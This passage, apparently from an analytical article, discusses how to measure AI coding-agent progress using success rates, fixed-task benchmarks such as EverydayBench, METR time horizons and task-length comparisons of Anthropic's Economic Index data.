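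The Claude Code study also suggests improvement. Success rates rose between October 2025 and April 2026 for people in software and in other occupations, while the estimated value of the average session increased by 27%. If more valuable work is usually harder, success rates rose even though requests became harder. But the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and users may also have become more skilled, so the newer models may not explain all of the improvement.

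Tests with fixed tasks avoid the problem of changing requests. In EverydayBench, OpenAI's Codex agent passed 22% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 49% with the later GPT-6.1 Sol at the same effort setting, but GPT-6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the EverydayBench results used Sonnet 4.5, so they don't measure how far success has risen since the January sample. METR's time horizons have also risen sharply since Sonnet 4.5, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the newest models' abilities are getting harder to measure.

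The same progress can also look very different when researchers measure it by task length instead of success rate. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Because success falls slowly with task length, a small improvement lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks.

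The same would happen with Anthropic's January lines. If success rose by 10 percentage points at every task length and the slopes stayed the same, the 50% point would move from 3.5 hours to about 6.5 in the API and from 19 hours to about 28 in chat, a gain three times as large from the same improvement. A future comparison should therefore report success rates at fixed task lengths, such as one hour and five hours, as well as the 50% point.

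The main texts of Anthropic's March and June 2026 Economic Index reports contain no such comparison. Updating the January chart will also be harder than rerunning the old analysis, because people now use Claude differently. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running tasks and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Its main results now combine ordinary chats with Cowork sessions. To measure progress since November 2025, Anthropic would need to separate the two and compare only the chats.
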